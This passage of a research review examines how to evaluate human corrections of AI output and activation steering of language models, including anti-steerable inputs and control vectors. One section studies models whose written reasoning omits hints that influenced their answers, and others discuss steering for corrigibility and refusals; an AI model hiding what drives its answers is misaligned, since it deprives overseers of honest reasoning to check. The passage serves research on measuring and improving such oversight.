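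At the other extreme, Pedersen found in *Judgment in macroeconomic output growth predictions* (2024) that judgment improved predictions of US economic growth for fewer than a third of economists. Pedersen couldn't see the economists' models, and so used the median of everyone's final predictions as the baseline. That median is hard to beat because it already includes the judgment of many economists, and some of their errors cancel out.

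The choice of baseline can reverse the conclusion drawn from a whole field of AI experiments. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined 370 results from 106 experiments that tested people alone, an AI alone, and the two together. They expressed each difference as Hedges' g, which is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, with a correction for small samples. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.64, a fairly large gain, but worse by 0.23 than whichever was better alone, the person or the AI.

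Two of the experiments used the same design and equally accurate AI systems:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

In over 95% of the systems, people saw the AI's suggestion and made the final decision. On the hotel reviews, these decisions were 14 points more accurate than those of people alone and 4 points less accurate than the AI's alone. On the birds, they were more accurate than either. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better than the AI at a task are also better at telling when to overrule it. Across all the experiments, the combination beat people alone by 0.46 when people were better than the AI, and fell short of the AI alone by 0.54 when the AI was better.

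Each baseline suits a different decision. If the law requires a doctor to make the diagnosis, the hospital should compare the doctor with and without AI. A company that already uses an AI's output and is deciding whether to pay someone to correct it should compare the corrected output with the uncorrected output. Someone who is free to use either a person alone or an AI alone should compare the combination with whichever of them performs better.

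That last baseline is slightly unfair to the combination, because the higher of two measured scores tends to be the luckier one. If two groups of 50 people were equally good, the higher of their averages would be about 0.08 standard deviations too high. This bias is too small to explain a shortfall of 0.23, and it is even smaller when one side is clearly stronger, as was often the case.

Most of those experiments predate today's chatbots, so *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) repeated the analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to find the papers and extract the numbers. Over 1,955 results from 420 papers, people with AI beat people alone by 0.53. But only 171 of the results included a test of the AI alone, and in those, people with AI scored 0.35 below whichever did better alone, the people or the AI. The other results, more than 90% of the total, can't show whether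 the person added anything to the AI. The researchers checked the agents' work on only 30 papers at each stage, and they warn that the experiments with an AI-only test may be unusual.

Other findings are more encouraging. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) reanalysed the 74 papers in the 2024 review and found better results where people received both feedback on their performance and explanations from the AI. In *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2026), people answered 55.5% of questions correctly on their own, and GPT-4o did better with a human partner than alone. People also improved on questions that the AI couldn't solve alone, so they weren't merely copying its answers.

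People can also combine their judgment with a model's instead of overruling it. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a study of more than 40,000 diagnoses, in which pooling the opinions of doctors and AI systems gave better results than either group alone. Doctors and AI systems make different mistakes, so pooling cancels some of them. Pooling also gives some weight to a correct AI suggestion that a doctor with the power to overrule it might have discarded. Reducing the weight of a forecaster's correction has a similar effect.

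### Correcting a concept inside the model

Some models let a person correct an intermediate step instead of the final answer. A concept bottleneck model first uses an image x to predict concepts ĉ = g(x) that people understand, such as the colour of a bird's wing. It then predicts the species ŷ = f(ĉ) from those concepts alone. If a user sees that the model got the wing colour wrong, they can replace that value in ĉ, and the model recalculates ŷ.

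Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, tested corrections on bird photographs and on knee X-rays, which the model graded for arthritis. They corrected the model by replacing predicted concepts with the true values from the dataset, then measured how the final error changed. On the X-rays, replacing two of the ten concepts reduced the typical error from over 0.4 of a grade to about 0.3.

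The test simulates a person who never makes a mistake, which is why Koh and colleagues call their bird results "still optimistic". The bird results also have another problem. The researchers set the "true" concepts by majority vote within each species, so if most crows in the data had black wings, every crow counted as having black wings. A correction therefore gave the model information derived from the right answer, the bird's species, which a person looking at an unusual crow would not have.

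Even perfect corrections can make a model's output worse. When Koh and colleagues trained one X-ray model with too little emphasis on getting the concepts right, correcting the concepts slightly increased the model's error. Its second stage had learned to use the first stage's own versions of the concepts, so it predicted less well from accurate values.

The way a correction is made also matters. *A Closer Look at the Intervention Procedure of Concept Bottleneck Models* (2023) tested marking a concept as absent when the relevant part of the bird is out of sight. The test used only birds for which the model had already predicted every concept correctly, so corrections should have changed nothing, but the error rose to more than seven times its original level. A black tern has black wings whether or not they are in the picture, so marking them as "not black" points the model to another species.

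*Human Uncertainty in Concept-Based AI Systems* (2023) criticised the assumption that people are always certain and correct, but the assumption remains common. *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (2026) still simulates corrections with the true values, and reports that accuracy rises steadily as more concepts are corrected. This shows that the model can use correct information, but not that people will supply it.

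Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*, gave people the sliders. Twelve dermatology doctors and trainees each diagnosed ten images of skin lesions with help from a concept bottleneck model, and 104 other people played blackjack with one. The doctors' changes mostly made the concepts more accurate, but on the whole they didn't improve the model's diagnoses. The doctors who used the sliders were right 78.6% of the time, compared with 78.0% for those who didn't, a difference too small to mean anything with twelve people. In blackjack, people's changes reduced the accuracy of the good model, but they helped or did no harm when the researchers had deliberately weakened the model.

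Furby and colleagues suggest that the model and the participants weighted the concepts differently. A doctor may correct a feature that doctors consider very important but that barely affects the model's diagnosis. Only 14 of the doctors' 93 changes altered the diagnosis, but Furby and colleagues classed nearly half of the 93 as attempts to adjust or explore the model, which shouldn't be counted as failed corrections. The test with true values measures the most that corrections could achieve, while this study measured what people did after a short tutorial. A fair estimate for trained staff probably lies between the two results.

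### People choose what to correct

Outside simulations, people don't choose at random which outputs to change. The doctors in Furby's study had agreed with the model's first diagnosis on 82% of the images they left alone and 66% of those they corrected. The forecasters at the three manufacturers also chose sensibly. The software's median forecast was about 10% too low where they raised it, 14% too high where they lowered it, and only 1% too high where they left it alone.

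Comparing corrected outputs with uncorrected ones is misleading, because the two groups can differ before anyone makes a correction. When the manufacturers' staff raised forecasts, the MAPE of those forecasts rose from 29.1% to 39.6%. The forecasts they left alone had a MAPE of 60.5%, so comparing the two groups would wrongly suggest that raising forecasts helped. With MdAPE, the same comparison would wrongly suggest that it did harm. Raising the forecasts reduced their median error from 20.2% to 17.6%, but those left alone had a median error of 13.6%.

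The studies by Davydenko, Fildes and their colleagues avoid this error by comparing each corrected forecast with its own original. The result still applies only to the kind of forecast that people chose to correct. In the study of 412 products, the 10% improvement is for the 4,779 forecasts that the experts changed. We shouldn't expect the same improvement from making them change the other 2,103, where they presumably had nothing to add.

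Researchers can create the same problem when they choose which cases to correct. *Caption Bottleneck Models* (2026) reports that adding one concept to an image's caption raised accuracy by 12 to 14 points. The test covered only the 20 classes that the model most often got wrong, and the added concept came from the correct class. On a set of flower photographs with 102 classes, the gain was 12.2 points. If the classes were equally large and the other 82 gained nothing, the overall gain would be about 2.4 points. *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) corrected concepts across two whole test sets, which is a better guide to the average effect. Its corrections also came from labels rather than people.

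A company could find out whether people should review more outputs by having them correct a random sample and comparing the results with the originals. It could test a change in how they work by randomly assigning people to the old or new method. *Algorithmic Transparency in Forecasting Support Systems* (Feddersen, 2024) used random assignment to compare three versions of a forecasting tool. Showing users how the software had built up its forecast reduced harmful corrections, while letting them adjust each component separately led to the worst corrections overall. Users were most satisfied with the version that explained nothing, so asking them which tool was best would have given the wrong answer.

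## How often does steering push a model the wrong way?

A steering vector normally acts on every input, including those where it pushes the model the wrong way. On Llama 2 7B Chat, the model researchers have studied most for this, contrastive activation addition (CAA) has a positive average effect but backfires on about a third of test questions.

### One vector for every input

CAA averages the differences in activations between answers that show a behaviour and answers that don't. In the usual version, each training example is a question with two labelled options, and the researcher records the activations at the label of each option. Averaging is meant to cancel out whatever is specific to each question and leave only the difference due to the behaviour.

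The effect on a single input is the change in logit difference:

Δm = logit difference with steering − logit difference without steering

Suppose a question offers $10 now or $100 in a week, and the vector is meant to make the model short-sighted. If the logit difference in favour of the $10 falls from −3 to −4, then Δm is −1 and the input is anti-steerable.

Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) first reported the problem and introduced the term in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*. They tested CAA with Llama 2 7B Chat and Qwen 1.5 14B Chat on 40 sets of questions, most of them about a model's personality or its attitudes to risky behaviour. On several sets, steering had the opposite of its intended effect on nearly half of the inputs. Earlier work had mostly reported averages, which hid this.

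Tan and colleagues tried seven steering strengths from −1.5 to 1.5 and fitted a straight line to the logit differences. They called an input anti-steerable if the line sloped downwards. An input can have a negative Δm without being anti-steerable. If the logit difference is −3 at a strength of −1, +1 without steering and +0.5 at a strength of +1, the line slopes upwards, but adding the vector still gives a worse result than leaving the model alone.

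Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) used the before-and-after definition in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*. They steered only Llama 2 7B Chat, on 36 of these question sets, building each vector from 250 examples and testing it on 500 other questions. They tried seven ways of building the vectors, such as adding instructions or worked examples to the training prompts. All seven had a positive effect on average, and none was clearly best. About a third of the inputs moved the wrong way, ranging from 3% on the best question set to 50% on the worst.

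Braun's thesis, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, gives a breakdown. The ranges cover the seven kinds of training prompt:

| Question sets | Mean change in logit difference | Inputs that moved the wrong way |
|---|---|---|
| All 36 | Positive for every kind of prompt | 29% to 43% |
| Six most steerable | 2.12 to 3.15 | 9.5% to 22.5% |
| Six least steerable | Negative for some kinds of prompt | About half |

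A vector unrelated to the behaviour would probably push about half of the inputs the wrong way. Compared with that baseline, steering works well on the best question sets and no better than chance on the worst. Overall, it pushes a third of inputs the wrong way, which is closer to chance than to reliable control.

### How a few large shifts make a positive average

Here are invented results for 12 questions, grouped by what happened to them:

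| Questions | Logit difference before | Logit difference after | Change | Likelier answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −7.0 | −2.0 | +5.0 | Unwanted both times |
| 6 | +2.0 | +2.1 | +0.1 | Wanted both times |
| 4 | +0.5 | −0.5 | −1.0 | Wanted, then unwanted |

Steering reduced the number of questions on which the model prefers the wanted answer from ten to six. The vector still appears to work if judged by the mean change, which is (2 × 5 + 6 × 0.1 − 4 × 1) / 12 = +0.55, or by the share of questions that moved the right way, which is two thirds. The mean is positive only because of the two large shifts, and neither was large enough to change an answer.

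The mean probability of the wanted answer falls too, by about 6 percentage points, because a shift from −7 to −2 raises that probability only from 0.1% to 12%.

An anti-steerable input doesn't always result in a lost answer. If the last four questions had started at +6 and ended at +5, a third of the inputs would still have moved the wrong way, but no answer would have changed. A researcher should therefore report both the share of inputs that moved the wrong way and the gains and losses in answers.

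### Why the same vector helps one input and harms another

Part of the explanation is the multiple-choice format. Tan and colleagues randomised which option, (A) or (B), showed the behaviour, so that the vector wouldn't simply encode a letter. The models were still easier to steer when the wanted answer had a particular letter, and that letter differed between question sets. The same happened with "Yes" and "No".

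Suppose a vector adds 0.5 to the logit difference by promoting the behaviour, but also pushes the model towards (B) by 1. Questions whose wanted answer is (B) shift by +1.5, and those whose wanted answer is (A) shift by −0.5. With equal numbers of each, the mean is +0.5, yet half of the inputs are anti-steerable. Tan and colleagues found two clusters of effects on some question sets, including the one about short-sighted choices. The answer letters and the yes-or-no wording explained much of the variation between inputs on some sets, but little on others.

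Braun and colleagues looked for a cause in the training examples. If a behaviour corresponds to one direction in the model's activations, the differences for individual examples should point roughly the same way. They measured this with cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. Steering had larger effects and produced fewer anti-steerable inputs on question sets whose differences were more closely aligned with the steering vector.

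Braun's thesis adds that disagreement makes the vector shorter, because differences that point in opposite directions cancel. On the most steerable question sets, the individual differences were about twice as long as the steering vector on average. On the least steerable, they were more than four times as long. These ratios can be converted into a measure of agreement. If dᵢ is the difference for example i, θᵢ its angle to the steering vector v, and v the mean of all the dᵢ, then

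mean of |dᵢ| cos θᵢ = |v|

Dividing both sides by the mean length of the differences gives an average cosine, weighted by length, of about 0.5 for the most steerable sets and below 0.25 for the least steerable. So even in the most steerable sets, a typical example's difference points about 60 degrees away from the vector meant to represent it.

A shorter vector also gives a weaker push, which may account for some of the difference in average effect. A weaker push is a poor explanation for the reversals, however, because shrinking a small push reduces its effect without changing the sign.

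The thesis also measures how well the vector separates activations for wanted answers from activations for unwanted ones. It projects both groups onto the line through their averages, then divides the distance between the averages by the typical spread around them. The groups are far apart on steerable question sets but overlap on less steerable ones. The thesis concludes that one fixed direction is too simple for some behaviours.

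The same paper found that adding instructions or worked examples to the training prompts made the differences agree much more closely, so that ten training examples were enough for a stable vector on most question sets. Yet these vectors steered no better. The differences may have agreed because the prompts all contained the same instruction, rather than because the model represented the behaviour more cleanly. Agreement helps to predict which behaviours will be hard to steer, but increasing it doesn't seem to make them easier to steer.

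Anti-steerability also depends on the vector, so an input that one vector steers the wrong way may respond well to another. Vectors built from different prompts for the same behaviour had cosine similarities as low as 0.07, and some of them tended to work on different questions.

### Converted and regressed reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before answering, which lets people check how they reached their answer. This is useful only if the reasoning mentions what influenced the model. Nguyen, Cox and colleagues (2026), in *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, gave models multiple-choice questions with a hint towards a wrong option, such as the supposed opinion of a Stanford professor. They then tried to steer the models towards mentioning the hint in their reasoning.

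They compared the model's trace (its written reasoning) on each question with and without steering. A trace counts as converted if it mentions the hint only with steering, and as regressed if it mentions the hint only without steering. These are their results for Gemma-3 12B, the largest of the three models they tested. BBH is a set of difficult reasoning tasks, and GPQA is a set of graduate-level science questions.

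| Questions | Hint | Converted | Regressed | Net change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Professor's opinion | 29% | 3% | +26 |
| BBH | Professor's opinion | 13% | 3% | +10 |
| GPQA | Professor's opinion | 22% | 16% | +6 |
| GPQA | Improperly obtained tip | 28% | 9% | +18 |
| GPQA | Clue about the grading | 15% | 15% | +1 |

(Some net changes differ from the subtraction because of rounding.)

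On GPQA with the professor's opinion, about 45% of the unsteered traces didn't mention the hint. Steering made roughly half of these mention it, but measuring only these failures would miss that steering also removed the mention from about 29% of the traces that had one. The net change of 6 points has a 90% interval of about ±9 points, so it could easily be chance. On MMLU, steering fixed about three quarters of the failures and removed the mention from only about 5% of the traces that had one.

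The net change is how much the overall rate will move if a developer steers every input. The conversions are the failures that steering could repair if the developer applied it only where it was needed, which would require identifying those inputs in advance. *When is Your LLM Steerable?* (2026) tries to predict from a model's internal states whether a steering attempt will succeed before the model has written its full answer. Without such a prediction, counting only the conversions exaggerates the benefit.

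A large number of conversions also doesn't show that the vector pushes in a particular direction. Nguyen and colleagues point out that a strong but badly aimed intervention could disturb the reasoning enough to convert some traces and regress others. This seems to have happened with the clue about grading, where 30% of the traces changed but the net change was near zero. Steering with control vectors of the same size but no intended meaning could show how many of these changes any disturbance would cause.

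Even a net gain in mentions may not be the improvement people want, since a model could mention a hint it didn't use. Nguyen and colleagues therefore looked at the traces that ended in the hinted answer. On MMLU, the share of these that didn't mention the hint fell from 31% to 5%, which is good evidence that steering made the reasoning more open. On GPQA with the same hint, it only fell from 39% to 37%. The extra mentions there were mostly in traces that didn't end in the hinted answer.

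The two smaller models, Gemma-3 4B and Qwen-3.5 9B, showed little net change overall. For all three models, the effect of a vector depended mainly on the questions and hints used for testing, and hardly at all on those used to build it. Four ways of building the vector also gave similar results. Tan and Braun had found much the same with short answers, where steerability depended mostly on the question set. A researcher whose vector fails on some kind of question is therefore unlikely to fix the problem just by rebuilding it. (Nguyen and colleagues steered at different layers for different questions, so the layer may explain some of the variation.)

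### Multiple choice and open-ended text

All of Tan's and Braun's figures come from questions with two options. The vectors came from the same kind of question, so they may partly encode how to pick an option. In the corrigibility example from Pres and colleagues, the steered model agreed to a change when it could choose between yes and no, but not when it had to reply in its own words.

Pres and colleagues wanted to test steering in a more realistic setting without having to judge free text. They took 50 open-ended prompts for each behaviour and had GPT-4 write two continuations of each prompt, one showing the behaviour and one opposing it. They then measured how likely Llama 2 7B Chat was to write each continuation, with and without steering, and reported the change for each type of continuation separately. They focused on the continuations where the unsteered model had the weakest preference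 for the behaviour, because those left the most room for improvement.

These are the average changes in log-likelihood, after rescaling, for the quarter of continuations with the most room to improve. The first row is for inference-time intervention, which steers a model by adjusting selected attention heads, and the rest are for CAA.

| Intended effect | Wanted continuation | Unwanted continuation | Change in the gap |
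|---|---|---|---|
| More truthful | +0.08 | −0.08 | +0.16 |
| Less hallucination | +0.03 | −0.04 | +0.07 |
| More corrigible | −0.01 | −0.04 | +0.03 |
| More short-sighted | −0.02 | −0.05 | +0.03 |

The last two interventions made both the wanted and the unwanted continuation less likely, so the model became more likely to write something else. All four interventions succeeded if judged by the gap alone, and a logit difference can hide the same problem.

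Whether this counts as failure depends on the purpose. To stop a model from producing toxic text, it may be enough to make toxic continuations less likely, whatever replaces them. But getting a model to accept corrections requires making the accepting replies more likely.

The evidence against the corrigibility vector is weaker than that against the short-sightedness vector. Its effect on wanted continuations was tiny, and the size of the effect varied as Pres and colleagues included more continuations. They also rescaled each model's scores using just two of its own continuations, so a shift in either could have produced some of these small changes. GPT-4's continuations may also differ from anything Llama would write.

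### Do newer models behave better?

The best evidence on anti-steerable inputs still comes from Llama 2, a model released in 2023. Tan and colleagues found that similar question sets were steerable in Qwen 1.5, which suggests the problem isn't limited to Llama.

Azizi, Fayyazi and colleagues (2026), in *The Sharp Directions Are Against You*, tested CAA on Qwen2.5 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. They report that the vector had the wrong sign in at least one model on three of four tasks. The clearest evidence comes from the text the models wrote, where a vector meant to strengthen refusals of harmful requests reduced the refusal rate from 78% to between 36% and 44% in Qwen, depending on the layer, and from 62% to between 24% and 52% in Llama.

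Their "anti-steer rate" is harder to interpret and isn't comparable to Braun's. It is the share of inputs on which the steered model gives the wanted word a lower probability than the unwanted one, without subtracting the unsteered model's preference. If the unsteered model strongly favours the unwanted word, an input can count as anti-steered even though steering helped. This probably explains why random vectors had rates of 60% to 86% in most of their tests, when a before-and-after comparison should give roughly 50%.

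Azizi and colleagues attribute this to curvature. In a few directions, small changes to the steering vector cause large and erratic changes in the model's output, and an ordinary CAA vector points slightly in those directions. They estimated the 15 most sensitive directions and removed them from the vector, which reduced its squared length by only about 1% to 5%. The refusal rate then rose to 88% to 98% in Qwen and 74% to 76% in Llama. In the four refusal tests where the original vector had the wrong sign, reversing it was 23 to 38 percentage points less effective than removing the sensitive directions.

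The repair is good evidence that those directions caused much of the damage, at least in these tests. It doesn't rule out Braun's explanation, since a vector can both average over conflicting examples and point in sensitive directions. Azizi and colleagues also built each vector from only 20 pairs of examples. In Braun's thesis, ordinary CAA vectors for most question sets needed about 150 pairs to become stable, so some of the bad directions may have been noise that more data would have averaged out.

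Raj found more encouraging results on four models, including the same three. Sycophancy vectors built from questions on one subject moved the average score on another subject the right way in 14 of 16 tests, although the effect was clearly distinguishable from chance in only 9. Hallucination vectors moved the average the right way in 7 of 8 tests on a separate set of questions about truthfulness. These are averages over two-choice questions, so steering could still have moved the score the wrong way on many individual questions. In free text, Raj's refusal and hallucination vectors didn't work reliably in both directions.

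Newer work also disagrees about how to predict success. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) found that steering tended to work better when the two groups of activations were better separated. This held across several model families, as Braun had found for Llama 2. Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, found no such relationship for 50 behaviours in Llama 3.1 8B (correlation −0.045). But they measured the distance between the positive and negative examples, not that distance relative to the spread. They also scored how strongly the steered text showed a trait, not how much steering had changed it. Their result is a good reason not to judge a vector by its size, but it doesn't refute Braun's.

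Increasing the steering strength doesn't reliably help. Bas and Novak found that as the strength rose, traits usually became more visible in the text, then less visible again. In *Probabilistic Concept-Aware Steering for Trustworthy LLM Inference* (2026), about a quarter of prompts hardly responded at ordinary strengths. The paper calls these prompts anti-steerable too, although not responding is different from moving the wrong way. A strength of 8 almost always shifted the logit difference, but the text often became incoherent or went off topic.

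## Is the gain due to what the intervention was meant to change?

An intervention can fix every failure it targets and still not work the way its developers think. Yuan and Vlachos (2026), in *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models*, gave a very small model, Llama 3.2 1B Instruct, pairs of statements and asked whether the second followed from the first ("entailment") or conflicted with it ("contradiction"). The model answered "entailment" almost every time, and in one test it missed all 4,957 contradictions. It correctly accepted that if Alice is a friend of Bob, then Bob is a friend of Alice, but it also wrongly accepted that if Alice is married to Bob, then Alice is married to Alice.

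Yuan and Vlachos built a steering vector by comparing the model's activations on contradictions it got wrong with its activations on contradictions it got right when given worked examples. The vector raised accuracy on contradictions to 100%, and at first they found no side effects on other pairs. They then applied the same vector to 500 pairs whose correct answer was "entailment". Accuracy fell from 99.6% to 40.4%, because the model now called 298 of these pairs contradictions, up from 2.

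The vector pushed the model towards the word "contradiction", regardless of how the statements were related. The researchers had built it from the difference in activations between examples the model got right, where it had written "contradiction", and examples it got wrong, where it had written "entailment". That difference therefore also reflected which word the model wrote. As the researchers point out, the side effects had been zero only because they had at first applied the vector to contradictions alone, which in practice would require already knowing the answers.

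### A test on questions the model already gets right

The test that exposed this has four steps:

1. Find kinds of question that the unsteered model gets right at least 95% of the time, and that have the same possible answers as the ones it fails.
2. Steer the model on all of these questions.
3. Count the right answers it loses and how many of the errors give the answer that the vector promotes, and use McNemar's test to check that the loss isn't chance.
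4. If accuracy is still at least 95%, count the intervention as a repair of the model's reasoning. If accuracy has fallen and most errors give the promoted answer, count it as a mere push towards that answer.

Researchers often check for side effects on unrelated tasks, such as trivia, but these wouldn't reveal that an intervention had made the model more likely to answer "contradiction" whether or not it was correct. That is hardly ever a plausible answer to a trivia question, so the model's answers would rarely change. The fault would show only on questions where the model could wrongly answer "contradiction".

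The test is better at exposing a false repair than at confirming a real one, because a vector could pass by reacting to a superficial cue, such as the same name appearing twice in the second statement. Without the 95% requirement, a push towards one answer could also be mistaken for better reasoning. Qwen 3.5 9B got only 45.2% of the entailment pairs right, and its accuracy rose to 74.2% because its vector happened to push towards "entailment".

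Two other experiments support the diagnosis. Adding a constant to the logit of the promoted answer gave exactly the same accuracy as the vector on the contradictions and on three other reasoning tests. Steering only at the point where the model writes its verdict fixed all the contradictions, while steering only during the reasoning before the verdict fixed none. It is less clear whether weaker steering would have done less harm. Yuan and Vlachos write that strengths up to 0.5 were too weak to fix the contradictions, but their table shows 100% accuracy at 0.25 and 0.5.

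### What does a random direction rule out?

The simplest control is a random vector of the same length as the steering vector. If it raises the score as much, the gain can't be due to the steering vector's meaning. Yuan and Vlachos tried random vectors of the same length as theirs, and these changed no answers. Their steering vector so passed this control, even though it did little more than make one word more likely.

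The random-direction control is easy to pass partly because of geometry. In a space with thousands of dimensions, a random direction is almost exactly at right angles to any direction chosen beforehand. In *SteerCheck*, Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026) compared a CAA vector meant to reduce sycophancy in Qwen3 14B with 320 random directions, whose cosine similarities to it were typically about 0.014. The CAA vector raised the logit difference by 4.23, and none of the random directions matched it. But among all the control directions they tried, those with a similarity of only about 0.3 had 73% of its effect. Beating random directions therefore shows that the direction matters, but many rather different directions could have produced most of the same effect.

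Vectors of equal length can also disturb a model by very different amounts, because its output is more sensitive in some directions than in others. For a small push, the KL divergence between the outputs with and without steering is roughly

KL ≈ ½ c² vᵀFv

where c is the steering strength, v is the direction, and F is a matrix that describes how sensitive the output is in each direction. Matching the lengths leaves vᵀFv free to vary. Luo and colleagues therefore adjusted the strength of every vector until the KL divergence on a set of neutral prompts was about 0.1. This rules out the possibility that the steering vector wins simply by disturbing the model more. Raj used controls like this as well as random and shuffled ones, and all three left the average score almost unchanged, unlike the real steering vectors.

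### Random directions that change the behaviour

In the sycophancy experiment, random directions raised the score by 1.12 on average, or 26.5% of the CAA vector's effect. Small pushes in opposite directions have opposite effects, so the average over many random directions should be close to zero. These pushes were evidently large enough that the disturbance itself raised the score, whatever its direction.

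Jung, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs*, had OLMo 3.1 32B write stories, and steered it towards or away from events that change the relations between characters. They measured these social events as a share of all the main events in a story, with 100 stories per condition. At the two highest strengths, their random vector lowered the share by 6.6 and 7.8 percentage points. These are the effects of the real vector, in percentage points:

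| | Strength 16 | Strength 32 |
|---|---|---|
| Towards social events, compared with no steering | +17.1 | +26.1 |
| Away from social events, compared with no steering | −24.4 | −32.7 |
| Towards social events, compared with the random vector | +23.7 | +33.9 |
| Away from social events, compared with the random vector | −17.8 | −24.9 |

The vector looks better at removing social events when compared with no steering, and better at adding them when compared with the random vector. Someone deciding whether to use the vector should compare it with no steering, since that is what they would otherwise do. Comparing it with random vectors helps identify the cause of the effect, but one random vector isn't enough. The random vector may have lowered the share because any disturbance of that size does, or because it happened to point towards something relevant. Only a larger sample of random vectors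 could distinguish between these explanations.

### Shuffled labels

A stricter control builds a vector from the same training examples but shuffles their labels. For each pair of answers, the researcher randomly picks which one counts as showing the behaviour, then averages the differences as usual. The shuffling is meant to remove only the information about which answer shows the behaviour.

Often it doesn't. Let dᵢ be the difference in activations for pair i, and let u be the direction of the real steering vector. Shuffling gives each dᵢ a random sign, so the differences mostly cancel, along u as well as in other directions. With n pairs, the shuffled vector has a typical component along u of rms(dᵢ·u)/√n and a typical length of rms(|dᵢ|)/√n, where rms is the root mean square. But the researcher then scales the vector back up to match the real one, so only the ratio matters:

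typical cosine similarity to the real vector ≈ rms(dᵢ·u) / rms(|dᵢ|)

The √n cancels, so collecting more examples doesn't help. In the sycophancy experiment, the formula gives 0.61, and Luo and colleagues measured 0.58. A quarter of the shuffled vectors had a similarity above 0.5 to the real one, and about as many had a similarity below −0.5. Averaging over many shuffled vectors hides this because the two groups cancel out.

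Four of the 320 shuffled vectors had a larger effect than the real one, so the real vector narrowly missed the 1% significance threshold (p = 0.016). All four had similarities to the real vector above 0.80. Luo and colleagues keep the negative verdict but recommend reporting these similarities next to it, which seems right, since the vectors with larger effects were nearly the same as the real one.

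In Yuan and Vlachos's experiment, a shuffled vector also fixed 100% of the contradictions. They explain that this vector still lay close to the direction that separates the two answer words. By the argument above, different coin tosses could just as easily have produced a vector that pushed towards "entailment", so a single shuffled vector is weak evidence.

### Changing what the letters stand for

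In multiple-choice tests, a steering vector that promotes a letter can look like one that promotes a judgment. In *What Does Activation Steering Control?*, Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026) distinguished the two by keeping the vector fixed and reassigning the letters. Their questions asked whether a behaviour was taboo, normal or expected in a given context. Cooking on a boat, for example, is expected of the boat's chef but taboo for its engineer. They built vectors for four models with A standing for taboo, B for normal and C for expected. If A is then reassigned to "expected", a vector that promotes that judgment should favour A, while one that promotes the letter should still favour C.

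The table shows how much steering raised the log-likelihood of the target answer relative to the answer it was meant to replace, after subtracting the effect of random vectors. The middle column gives this effect for the original letters, and the last column gives it for the labels, wherever they have moved.

| A, B and C stand for | Effect on the original letters | Effect on the intended labels |
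|---|---|---|
| taboo, normal, expected (original) | 4.63 | 4.63 |
| taboo, expected, normal | 4.13 | 2.18 |
| normal, taboo, expected | 3.56 | 0.56 |
| expected, normal, taboo | 3.19 | 0.02 |
| normal, expected, taboo | 3.07 | −0.97 |
| expected, taboo, normal | 3.00 | −0.33 |

Under every new assignment, the vectors followed the letters more than the labels. The column averages roughly separate the two effects. Each label gets each letter equally often over the six assignments, so averaging cancels any push towards a letter in the last column and any push towards a label in the middle one. The averages are 3.6 for the letters and 1.0 for the labels. They add up to 4.6, almost exactly the original effect, so only a little over a fifth of the original gain came from the intended judgment.

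Each letter also had a fixed place in the list, so Gao and colleagues then varied the order of the options and replaced the letters with X, Y and Z or with 1, 2 and 3. In all four models, the symbol mattered more than its place in the list. A vector that had favoured C also tended to favour Z and 3, though much more weakly.

Nearly all of the letter effect came from a small part of the vector. Gao and colleagues found the directions in which a small change in the activations shifts the letters' logits relative to one another. The part along these directions had 15.4% of the vector's squared length and kept 96.3% of the effect, while the rest kept 1.0%.

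Other tests gave results more favourable to steering. When Gao and colleagues varied the symbols and their order as well, Qwen2.5 7B followed the labels more than the letters. On a set of questions about whether an action is bad, ok or good, the pooled results favoured the labels under every new assignment. They also replaced the letters with the label words or with made-up codewords such as "dax", and scored how clearly the vectors' effect stood out from that of random vectors. The score was 4.94 with the original letters, 0.00 with the letters reversed, 5.49 with words and 4.71 with codewords. The vectors evidently contained some of the intended meaning, but when the answers were letters, the push towards a letter could hide it.

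### A rival target

A vector can also raise the right score by promoting something broader than its target. Xu and Sun (2026), in *Steering Vectors for Competing Ethical Frameworks Are Interchangeable*, built one vector for Kantian deontology, in which an act's rightness depends on the rule behind it, and one for act utilitarianism, in which it depends on how much welfare results. Each vector was the difference between a model's activations when it was asked to decide a moral dilemma by one theory and its activations when no theory was named. Another model then scored every response from 0 to 1 for how far it applied each theory.

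The control for each vector is the vector for the other theory. Write K(v) and U(v) for the Kantian and utilitarian scores under vector v. The specificity of the pair is

½ [ K(v_K) − K(v_U) + U(v_U) − U(v_K) ]

If both vectors only make the model reason more about ethics, the terms cancel and the specificity is zero. Xu and Sun set 1/12 as the smallest useful specificity and used an equivalence test to check whether the vectors fell short of it.

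On eight new dilemmas, naming a theory in the prompt gave a separation of 0.74 to 0.98 in the three models tested. The vectors gave a separation below 1/12 in every version, and the highest upper confidence bound was about 0.05. At the higher strength, the two vectors produced the same response word for word in 5% to 31% of cases, depending on the model, although in Qwen this was mostly because neither vector had changed anything.

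The vectors had cosine similarities of 0.84 to 0.90. If two vectors have equal length and a cosine similarity of c, the part that distinguishes them has (1 − c)/2 of the squared length, which here is 5% to 8%. The shared part resembled the vector for a general instruction to apply some ethical framework. A random vector doesn't represent such an instruction, so even a large advantage over random vectors couldn't show that a vector promotes one theory in particular.

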